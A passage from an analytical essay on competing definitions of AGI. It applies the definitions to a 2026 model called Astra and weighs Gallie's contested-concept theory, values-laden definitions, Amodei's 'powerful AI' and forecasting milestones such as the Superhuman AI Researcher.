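The new test will also need a fair human baseline. Bauschard describes a thought experiment by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which a machine with only the knowledge of 1910 has to discover general relativity. Einstein is the only person known to have done that. If ARC Prize tested members of the public on smaller inventions, as it tested them on the games, it could still compare machines with ordinary people.

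### The critics' answers

Gary Marcus (2026) thought Astra was probably a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he welcomed its use of explicit symbols to describe the games, an approach he had advocated for years. But he did not consider its score proof of AGI, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are hard to check. When Huang made his announcement, Marcus replied that it contained "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports.

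Marcus suggested trying Astra on ten tasks from his earlier bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI. The bet, at odds of 10 to 1, was about what AI could do by the end of 2027. One task is to watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh, and another is to master a new video game within hours. The AGI Society reports that they would regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

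As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had done any of the tasks. That may be too harsh, because one of them is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that software can check, and Astra did this for Navier–Stokes. But the task covers arbitrary proofs, and Astra's was only one.

Forrester accuses Marcus, with some justification, of moving AGI towards superintelligence. Three of the ten tasks require Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, and a machine that did only the other seven would fall short of eight. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but very few well-educated adults can write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Marcus could fairly reply that eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI without being necessary for it, but then failing at the tasks would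 be only weak evidence that a machine is not AGI.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. Such a failure would disqualify Astra under a definition that requires all human mental abilities, but would hardly matter under one that requires most of them.

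Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney had a different reason to doubt that Astra was AGI. She thought no definition was stable enough to judge it by. If she is right, it would be just as premature to say that Astra is not AGI. More usefully, she asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", what those humans do, and with which tools.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". As an example, he described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. This is weak evidence about Astra, which is a different model.

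### How reliable is Astra at work?

Economic definitions of AGI depend on whether someone can hand over a job and expect it to be finished. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Since an 80% success rate still means that one job in five fails, an employer who found that unacceptable would have to check even fairly short pieces of work.

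Judging by the two figures, Astra's abilities also seem uneven. If it made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, its chance of success would fall from 80% at 70 minutes to 50% at about 3.6 hours, rather than at 12. Presumably it either completes some kinds of long job reliably and fails at some kinds of short one, or often catches its own mistakes.

Results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which TNW summarises, are similarly mixed. Astra gained about 80 Elo points over its predecessor, Sol, on long knowledge-work projects, but lost roughly as many on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic importance. Elo ratings come from head-to-head contests, and an 80-point difference means the stronger side should win about 61% of the time.

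### The definitions applied to Astra

The table shows whether the Astra of September 2026 meets each definition (yes, no or undetermined). The last column gives the main reason or the missing evidence.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good: far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | No | The median player did at least as well on about 4% of game levels |
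| Bostrom: greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | No | It fails about one 70-minute job in five |
| Goertzel and Pennachin: solves varied problems, learns new ones and has some self-understanding | Undetermined | An agreed test of self-understanding |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Undetermined | A computable score and a threshold for AGI |
| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a person | Undetermined | Results on open-ended tasks |
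| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: competent at almost any information task | Yes | They thought the weaker models of 2023 qualified |
| DeepMind's grid: Emerging AGI | Yes | ChatGPT had this rating in 2023 |
| DeepMind's grid: Competent AGI | Undetermined | A comparison with skilled adults on most mental tasks |
| Hendrycks and co-authors: full marks in ten mental abilities | No | It still makes things up, which costs marks |
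| Nilsson: can do the jobs people do | No | It cannot wash dishes or mend a roof |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Undetermined | A dated list of work and scores for people doing it |
| METR: automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level | No | It is too unreliable on long jobs |
| Huang in March: can create a $1 billion company | Undetermined | A company that it has created |
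| Forrester: competent AGI | Yes | It works in one domain under close supervision |
| Karnofsky: causes a change as large as the industrial revolution | No | No such change had happened |

The negative verdicts are easier to reach than the positive ones because a single failure can be enough. Artificial Analysis found that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on its knowledge test, compared with 92% for Sol, which is a big improvement but still rules out full marks for recall. To confirm that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, testers would need a fair sample of that work and results for the people who do it.

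Financial markets offer indirect evidence about the industrial-revolution standard. Halperin argues that investors who expected AI to raise growth sharply would push up real interest rates, by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release made little difference to them. Bond prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong, and they don't show whether Astra could do a job that nobody has yet given it.

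Experts who accept every result for Astra could still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set a much lower threshold than METR does. Such disagreement therefore doesn't establish Huxiu's conclusion that Astra cannot be AGI, which assumes that a machine that had crossed the threshold would end the argument.

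## Should the term be kept, repaired or dropped?

Whether to keep "AGI" depends partly on what kind of disagreement people are having. People who disagree about Astra only because they use "AGI" in two senses can end the disagreement by using a different word for each sense. New words won't end it if they disagree about what is worth achieving.

### Gallie's conditions

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy, art and social justice, which people dispute endlessly although nobody is confused. He explained the idea with an imaginary sport in which each team plays in its own style and no score decides the championship. Each team's supporters insist that their team is the true champion.

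Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept:

- It is appraisive, meaning that anyone who applies it credits something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably disagree about how much each part matters.
- What counts as the achievement may change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends its own use against theirs.
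- All sides accept the authority of an exemplar, an original example from which the concept comes.
- The competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or improve the achievement.

The concept of AGI has several parts, and people weigh them differently. ARC Prize gives most weight to learning, and OpenAI's Charter to paid work. The concept is also open to change, since the uneven abilities of language models made many people reconsider what AGI should require. It is usually appraisive, because a company that announces AGI is claiming a great achievement. But people who want to ban AGI use the same word for a danger, and they may not value the achievement.

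It is less clear that each side knows about the others. Aguilera Briones thinks the rival parties recognise the dispute and use it to their advantage. That is true of researchers who publish definitions and of some executives. But many other people fall into what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar word makes them think everyone has the same goal. These people don't realise they mean different things, so theirs is not the kind of dispute Gallie described.

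Gallie's requirement of a shared exemplar is the hardest condition to meet. For democracy, he pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Nobody has built a machine that all sides accept as AGI, so the only candidate is the human mind, which isn't artificial. The sides also disagree on whose mind to use. Nilsson's employment test requires the skills of humanity as a whole, while Hendrycks and his co-authors use one well-educated adult. If the human mind counts, it is a much looser exemplar than Gallie's. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the sides share an exemplar and does not rely on one.

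Competition between definitions has sometimes been productive. For example, Chollet's objection to tests of skill led to three versions of ARC-AGI. The benefit of Jensen Huang's three announcements that AGI had arrived is less clear.

So AGI fits Gallie's theory only in part. Aguilera Briones predicts from this partial fit that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the disagreement. The prediction is probably correct, but it would also hold if the term were merely ambiguous.

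One way to tell the difference is to forbid the word. The dispute about Ledger, the imaginary office system, then disappears, because both sides already agree about what it can do. But suppose a labour official and an engineer have to decide whether a public laboratory should build a machine that does today's office work cheaply or one that learns quickly. They may still disagree without the word, because they want different things. Much of the argument about Astra resembles the dispute about Ledger, but decisions about research and regulation are often more like the laboratory example.

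### Values in definitions

*Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and two co-authors, is about what people want from intelligent machines. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, because calling a man cruel describes his behavior and condemns it. If "intelligent" works similarly, anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having, and that decision is partly political and ethical.

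The paper finds such decisions in many definitions. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they seem no harder to test than mental ones. Leaving them out treats mental work as more important and may influence which machines people build. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test for "Artificial Capable Intelligence" in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. This test rewards making money regardless of what the machine sells.

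Definitions that start out neutral tend not to stay that way. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, but they also made a value judgment, possibly a good one, when they argued that tests should include things people value for reasons other than money.

*Unsocial Intelligence* also draws on the history of human intelligence tests. Critics have argued that these tests disadvantage disabled people and people whose teachers expect little of them. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring remarked that "intelligence is what the tests test", and the paper takes this as a warning that researchers had reduced a broad idea to whatever they could measure, as benchmarks could do to AGI.

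Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors want people who write definitions to state their values, and a wider range of people to have a say. They do not think values make a definition defective.

One reply is that people can measure value-laden things. The paper lists health as a thick concept, yet doctors measure blood pressure. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, which raised the share of American adults classed as having it from about 32% to 46% without any change in their blood pressure. Choosing the threshold involved a value judgement about how much treatment is worth accepting to prevent a stroke, but measuring a patient's blood pressure does not. In the same way, once researchers have chosen ten abilities to test, GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is a fact that people of any political view can check.

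This reply shows that values do not make measurement impossible or scores arbitrary. But doctors can check a threshold against later strokes and heart attacks, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, whereas AGI has no such agreed outcome. A labour ministry might check a threshold against lost jobs and a safety engineer against accidents, and they could choose very different thresholds. The values argument is therefore stronger against a single official threshold for AGI than against measuring what machines can do.

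### Dropping AGI as a research goal

In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. Their best argument is scientific. It is hard to think of an experiment that would disprove a team's claim that its new training method is a step towards AGI, but anyone with the model can check a claim that the method halves the number of examples the model needs to learn a game.

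They also warn of "generality debt", by analogy with the "technical debt" programmers build up when they put off fixing messy code. A developer who promises a general system can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. This is easy because "general" has many meanings. The paper lists eight, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and whether the system has seen similar tasks in training.

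Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that luck and incentives often decide which goals researchers adopt. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, for decades, and it revived in the 2010s partly because suitable computer chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want the field to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

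The main objection is that breadth can be a useful goal even if nobody knows when it has been reached. Today's language models translate, write software and explain proofs because developers trained single systems on very varied material. If the field had funded only specific goals, it might have built a better translator and a better programming tool but missed the general system that does both. Pluralists could answer that general systems should be one goal among many, but AGI would then remain a goal, only without its special status. If the field needs a shared goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is a better aim than AGI but even harder to test.

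Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a different complaint in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, where they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to be hard to recognize and slow to have an effect. Its economic effects would depend on years of adoption, and some would also require people's permission. However capable an AI is, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher if people won't let it run large experiments on patients. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

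This was not quite true of every business. Under the terms OpenAI and Microsoft published in October 2025, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended certain payments. That clause was gone by the time Astra appeared, which made the point much stronger.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI systems might improve themselves rapidly, and they want early warning of it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, since AGI and rapid self-improvement could each come without the other. If so, governments may still need a milestone, but for rapid self-improvement rather than AGI.

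### "Powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI", which he dislikes, according to Krohn (2024), in *The Anthropic CEO’s Techno-Utopia*. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", which he defined in a 2024 essay. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition. In short, powerful AI has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
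- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable people.
- It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body of its own but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
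- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition is much more informative than the Charter's because it states how long the machine can work alone, what equipment it can use and roughly how fast it is. It also has a clear purpose, which is to identify the level of AI that makes Amodei worry about civilisation.

But "most relevant fields" has the same fault as "most economically valuable work", because it doesn't specify the fields or how many are enough. The comparison with Nobel laureates is also loose, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics or programming. If a machine proved famous theorems but wrote dull novels, people would argue about whether it was powerful AI, much as they now argue about AGI.

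Counting copies also makes the definition depend on how much computing power a model needs. Suppose two models are equally intelligent, but one needs a thousand times as much computing power to run. A data centre that could run two million copies of the more efficient model could run only 2,000 of the other, which would then not count as powerful AI. That makes sense if the concern is what the machines could do to the world, but not if the term is supposed to describe how intelligent they are.

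Kapoor and Narayanan object that the definition mixes capability with power. Writing difficult software depends on the machine's own ability, while ordering materials and directing experiments depend on the access people give it. Without that access, the same model would be just as clever but much less powerful. Amodei could reply that this is why he chose the word "powerful", but a regulator can't tell from a definition that includes access whether a model would be dangerous if someone gave it more access.

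The standard is also higher than most standards for AGI, because the machine must outperform the most capable people at remote work. In January 2026 Amodei thought such a machine might be one or two years away, or considerably further. By June he thought it likely if models kept improving predictably with more computing power for another year or two (Amodei 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). Both forecasts are about something more capable than ordinary human-level AI.

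### Separate milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the path to superintelligence into several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a company as having an "Automated Coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on two later milestones. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

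The best argument for these milestones is that each one matters for a stated reason. If AI can do AI research without people, it may start to improve itself quickly, as Good predicted, whatever its other abilities. A government worried about an intelligence explosion could watch for the Superhuman AI Researcher without first settling what counts as general intelligence.

Their main weakness is that a clear definition may still be hard to measure. The group's original model used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue.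 The milestone also depends on a choice no company will really face, between all its engineers and all its AI, so someone has to estimate which it would prefer.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the least precise of the three. Lifland and Halstead's group describes it in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. A machine that did all white-collar work at an ordinary professional standard would fit the first description but not the second. The phrase "virtually all" also raises the same problem of counting tasks as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

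### What definitions explain about forecasts

Differences in definition explain some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but the wording of the question also matters. The 2023 survey of AI researchers produced inconsistent median dates: 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

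Comparisons between forecasting methods have a similar problem. By early 2026 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions, was about 2033, 14 years earlier than the survey's date for machines that can do every task. Part of the difference comes from the website's easier criteria for AGI. Some may also come from the three years between the two forecasts or from the kind of people who use the site, and nobody can tell from the two dates alone how much each factor contributes.

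A better way to measure the remaining disagreement is to ask about a specific milestone. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at around 30% or lower. The question was precise, so most of this gap must have come from different beliefs about AI.

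OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 solved one of these problems 14 years before the deadline. A common way to score a forecast of something that happens is to subtract the forecast probability from 1 and square the result, so lower scores are better. An expert who said 81% gets 0.04, and one who said 30% gets 0.49. One event doesn't show which experts forecast better in general, but forecasts of "AGI" can't be scored even once if people disagree about whether it has happened, as they will.

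People who share a definition, a model and most of their evidence also disagree. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that its authors all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development much. The probabilities they gave for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Some of that range may come from the two descriptions of the milestone, but even for the Superhuman AI Researcher alone, their various methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

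People can even agree about future test scores and disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites Eli Lifland, who at the time expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thought it was decades away. An important difference between them was how much they thought benchmark scores revealed about progress towards human-level AI.

Fixed milestones also make it easier to see why a forecast has changed, because readers know that the target hasn't moved. In August 2026 the most optimistic of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group moved its forecast to 2027 in November, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.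 Even its most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The group may be reading too much into one uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to three times.

Definitions also affect what people decide to do. The same RAND report on forecasting describes policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

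### Repairing the term

Aguilera Briones would keep the term but require more information about each definition. His Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), published in June 2026, scores each definition on five criteria. An audit then covers who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a machine meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the wording.

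These are practical questions. If a small country passed a law that takes effect when AGI arrives, and the law used whatever definition was currently on an American company's website, the company could delay the law by editing a sentence. Aguilera Briones calls a country's ability to challenge, apply and revise such imported definitions "definitional sovereignty".

Applying part of the audit to some of the best-known cases gives these results:

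| Definition or test | Who decides whether a machine passes | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 | OpenAI's board | The two companies |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 | An expert panel, once OpenAI declares AGI | The two companies |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Graders, who choose the best tests available | The authors |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |

The 2025 change took the final decision away from a company with billions of dollars at stake, but the same two companies still control the wording. ARC Prize controls every part of its own test, but this matters less because it doesn't earn money when a machine passes.

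The main objection is that a good procedure can't fix a vague definition, and the expert panel of 2025 would have faced this problem too. An author's financial interest also doesn't make a definition wrong, as Aguilera Briones accepts. He compares a definition written by an interested party to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which deserves suspicion even if it is technically sound.

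The scheme is also untested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration himself, and he says others need to apply it independently before anyone can call it validated. He concedes that his criteria involve value judgments. The audit is probably the more useful half for now, since readers can answer most of its questions without agreeing on a score.

The scheme is based on what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called "explication", which means replacing an everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a purpose. Carnap's example was "fish", which included whales until zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. But zoologists largely agreed on what they wanted the word for. People want "AGI" for forecasting job losses, planning research, writing contracts and warning of danger, so a successful explication would probably produce several concepts, which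 is close to replacing the term.

### Keeping a loose word

A vague term can be useful for describing a distant goal, but it becomes less useful as the goal gets closer. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar argument about AGI in a 2026 essay, calling it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When all AI was narrow, the differences between those ideas hardly mattered. They matter now because today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others.

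Toner thinks the term "AGI" may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly below human level in most ways. People discussing AGI together can now mean different things by it, such as OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with tools, AI that could run civilisation without people, or a conscious copy of the human mind.

A contributor to *AGI is Here*, an online discussion, defends using the term loosely. The contributor argues that people will always disagree about the exact boundary, but that "minimum viable AGI" can still mark the stage at which it becomes reasonable, though not compulsory, to call a system AGI. Loose use works in conversation, where a listener can ask what the speaker means, but it works badly in a headline or a forecast because readers can't ask.

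Toner prefers to name the specific change that someone is concerned about. Someone worried about jobs could talk about AI that is as adaptable as a person, and someone worried about losing control could talk about AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She would still use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because she considers the term fuzzy but helpful for something that distant. One reader replied that misleading definitions of it were already appearing. The reader was right to worry, because in September the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for everything from chatbots to spam filters.

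### Do the new terms last?

A new term can develop the same faults as the old one once enough people use it. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the vocabulary from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. The older terms also stayed in use alongside these new ones.

Even the AI Futures Project's milestones have changed. In 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a Superhuman AI Researcher as one that matches the best person in the field at the whole job, works faster, and costs little enough for a company to run many copies. By November 2026, the definition was met when a company would choose AI alone over people alone. An AI could meet this definition without meeting the earlier one. Suppose a laboratory would make 80 units of progress a year with the best human team and no AI, 100 with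 AI alone, and 300 with both. It would choose AI over people, so the AI meets the 2026 definition. But adding people still triples the laboratory's progress, presumably because they do some things much better than the AI, so the AI may not be able to do the best researcher's whole job, as the 2025 definition requires.

The later definition could also become easier to meet without any improvement in AI. If researchers relied on AI for ten years and forgot how to work without it, the human team might manage only 60 units instead of 80. An AI that made 70 would then qualify. Comparing the AI with researchers from a stated year would prevent this, as it does for the economic definitions.

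The narrow milestone is still an improvement on AGI. It concerns one kind of work with a measurable result, the speed at which AI improves, so nobody has to add up the value of nursing, plumbing and law. It would not lapse just because AI research became cheap, whereas a status based on current prices can lapse when those prices fall. Replacing AGI with "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" helps much less, because the new term covers nearly everything that AGI was supposed to cover and sets a higher standard.

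In a contract, a law or a forecast, a narrow milestone with dated wording is therefore better than "AGI". Researchers can keep using the term for the broad aim of building more general systems, as Goertzel and Pennachin did, provided they state a more specific result when they report progress. Anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should give the definition and the evidence, and the announcement would usually be clearer if it used the definition instead of the term.
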